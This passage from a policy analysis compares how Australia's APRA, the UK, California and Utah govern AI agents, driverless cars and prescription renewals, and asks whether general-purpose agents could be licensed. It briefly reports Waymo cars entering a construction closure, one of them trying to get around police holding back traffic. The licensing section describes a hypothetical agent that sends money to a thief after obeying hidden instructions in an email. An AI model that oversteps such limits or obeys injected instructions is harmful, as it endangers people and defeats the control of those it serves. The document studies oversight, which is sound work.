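APRA found that the firms had not yet adapted their identity and access management to nonhuman users such as AI agents. Many boards were still learning what they needed to know about the technology to challenge their executives, and APRA saw too much reliance on vendors' presentations. Some firms depended on one supplier for several uses of AI, and few had shown that they could replace a critical supplier. Staff were also using AI tools outside the approved controls, often with only a written policy to stop them.

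APRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses, assign an owner from design to retirement, and involve people in high-risk decisions. If AI supports a critical operation, the firm needs a credible way to continue that operation without AI. For example, a bank that uses an agent to process loan applications would need staff or another system that could take over if the supplier withdrew the model. The contract should also give the bank enough information to notice when an update changes the agent's decisions.

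APRA's expectations combine software controls with the responsibility that boards and executives already have for a financial firm. APRA does not propose a register of agents or any duties for the agents themselves.

The six cyber security agencies want organisations to handle AI within their existing security frameworks. APRA also applies its existing rules to AI, but it criticises firms for treating AI risk as "just another technology". It thinks they apply the rules too mechanically and overlook, for instance, bias or changes in a model's behaviour. It particularly criticises firms for checking a system at only one point in time or on a small sample.

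The United Kingdom has also relied on existing regulators. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces a policy of regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The British government acknowledged in 2021 that, under this approach, different regulators may make inconsistent or overlapping demands. A bank's agent has an obvious regulator, but an agent that books a holiday, pays for it and handles the traveller's medical details could fall under several. Ritchie and colleagues want Britain to update its legal framework for AI agents.

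### Driverless cars in California

California's rules for driverless cars are binding, and the state grants permission piece by piece. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether, on which roads and in what conditions a company's cars may drive with nobody at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. Companies normally test with a safety driver, then without one, before they offer rides to the public. They must also show that they can cover $5 million in damages.

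Waymo, a sister company of Google, received its permissions in steps. In August 2023 the commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In March 2024 the commission approved an expansion to Los Angeles and freeways, and in November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public.

California withdrew Waymo's freeway permission on November 11, 2026. Fortune's article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided. After losing the permission, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

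California had approved different kinds of road separately, so it could withdraw approval for the kind where problems had arisen and leave the rest in place. It can also suspend all of a company's driverless permits, as the DMV did in October 2023 after a car from a rival company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage holds on freeways, the bar may cause some injuries by moving passengers into cars driven by people. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a road closure, where a mistake could kill a construction worker. Given that uncertainty, a temporary bar while Waymo fixes the problem is reasonable.

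In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has let officers send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which under state rules includes the company that supplies the self-driving technology. The notice matters mainly because the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permits. A human driver's ticket leaves other drivers free to carry on, but Waymo's cars all run on much the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them, and it makes sense to restrict the whole fleet.

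Product rules still apply when a company has a permit to drive. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The same software is therefore regulated both as a driver and as a car part, and Waymo is responsible for it under both sets of rules.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

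Utah is trying a similar approach in medicine. In January 2026, the state and the company Doctronic announced a trial in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily relax certain rules for a company if it accepts conditions.

When the trial began, Politico reported that the system could renew about 190 common drugs that a doctor had already prescribed, excluding injections and drugs for pain management and attention deficit disorder. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could handle that class alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance that covers the system, so a patient it harms has somebody to claim against.

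The review works like the refund agent's probation, and its size also limits what it can prove. After 250 renewals without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 mistakes in a class with 10,000 renewals a year. A dangerous drug combination that occurs once in 5,000 patients would probably not appear in the first 250. Doctors therefore need to keep checking a sample after the system starts to work alone.

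Doctronic supported its application with a comparison of 500 urgent care cases, in which its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan 99.2% of the time, or in all but four cases. The result is encouraging, but the task was different from the one Utah approved, and agreement with a doctor does not prove that the plan was right.

Some proposals would license clinical AI more broadly. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) asks whether AI should need a licence somewhat like a clinician's, since the approval process for medical devices suits products with a narrow, fixed use. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs, but only if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved or cleared it.

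A doctor's licence is much broader than Utah's list of drugs. It lets a newly qualified doctor treat almost any illness, because years of supervised work give some assurance that the doctor will recognise an unfamiliar case and refer the patient to a specialist. An AI system could pass the same examinations as a doctor but be worse at recognising what it does not know. Until researchers can measure that ability well, limiting an AI system to a list of drugs is safer than giving it a general licence.

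### How the authorities compare

The table compares the authorities on the five governance questions. California and Utah set binding conditions for the companies they admit, and APRA enforces existing duties. The other three offer guidance or voluntary standards.

| Authority | What does anyone check before use? | Who grants authority? | Who watches? | How does anyone correct or stop it? | Who pays for harm? |
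|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The firm assesses risks and tests the agent | The firm or user, within the user's own permissions | Trained staff and automated monitoring | Staff reject actions or take the agent offline | Left to existing law, with the deployer accountable |
| Six cyber security agencies | The organisation tests security and models likely attacks | Designers and operators, starting with low-risk tasks | Staff, using logs and separate monitoring systems | Operators reduce permissions or restore an earlier version | Left to existing law |
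| NIST | Standards still in development | The person or firm that delegates to the agent | Investigators, through logs that lead back to that person | Standards still in development | Left to existing law |
| APRA | The firm assesses risk and security | The firm, under a strategy its board oversees | The firm, its auditors and APRA | The firm switches to a fallback; APRA can take enforcement action | Left to existing law |
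| California (driverless cars) | The state reviews the company's application and testing | The state, by type of road and conditions | The company, police and the state | The state restricts or suspends permits | Usually the company, which must show it can cover $5 million |
| Utah (prescriptions) | Doctors review 250 renewals in each class of drugs | The state, by list of drugs | The company, doctors and the state | The state can end the trial | The company, through malpractice insurance |

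None of these authorities gives an agent legal duties of its own, and none has gone as far as Argentina's bill on companies run by AI.

### Whether general-purpose agents could have licences

Licensing suits driving and prescription renewal because each is a single job with a long record of what good work looks like, and the state can specify which roads or drugs a license covers. A general-purpose agent might book travel, rewrite a contract and pay suppliers in one day. No single test covers all of that, and a general exam would be a poor guide to how the agent handles one firm's contracts.

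A regulator could instead license each task separately, but the number of tests would grow quickly. Suppose an agent needs licences for 20 tasks, its developer updates the model eight times a year, and each test uses 300 cases. Testing every task after every update would take 48,000 cases a year. Computers could mark some of them, such as whether an invoice total is correct, but people would have to judge many of the others.

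Regulators could reduce the burden by requiring a new test only after a major change, and only for tasks where a mistake could do serious harm. But it is hard to know which changes are major. IMDA warns that in complex systems a small change to one agent can affect others. Continuous monitoring, which APRA also asks for, would help catch problems the tests missed and would make the licence depend on the agent's continued performance.

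Separate tests can also miss dangers that arise when an agent combines tasks. An agent might pass one test for reading customers' emails and another for paying suppliers, yet send money to a thief because an email contained hidden instructions. Twenty tasks form 190 possible pairs, and a longer job may combine many more than two tasks. A regulator would therefore have to test the agent with the tools and permissions it will actually have.

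Licensing AI agents would require regulators to decide who should hold the licence. Waymo develops its driving software and runs the service, so California can deal with one company. Control of a general-purpose agent is usually split between developer and deployer. If the developer held the licence, it would not cover a bank's later decision to give the agent access to customers' accounts. If the bank held it, the bank would be responsible for that decision, but it could not keep the licence up to date unless the developer told it about changes to the model.

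Enforcement would also be harder. Police and other drivers can see a car go around a roadblock, but when an agent misreads a contract, the mistake happens inside a company's own systems. The company may not notice, and if it does, it has a reason to keep quiet. A licensing authority would need reports of serious mistakes, access to logs and staff who understand them. APRA found that even the risk and audit teams of large financial firms often lacked the specialist skills and tools for this.

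Licensing therefore looks more practical for particular high-stakes uses than for general-purpose agents. A state might license an insurer to use a particular model with a particular set of tools to pay claims of up to $5,000, and require the insurer to report any change to this setup. The insurer could still use the same model to summarise meetings without a licence.
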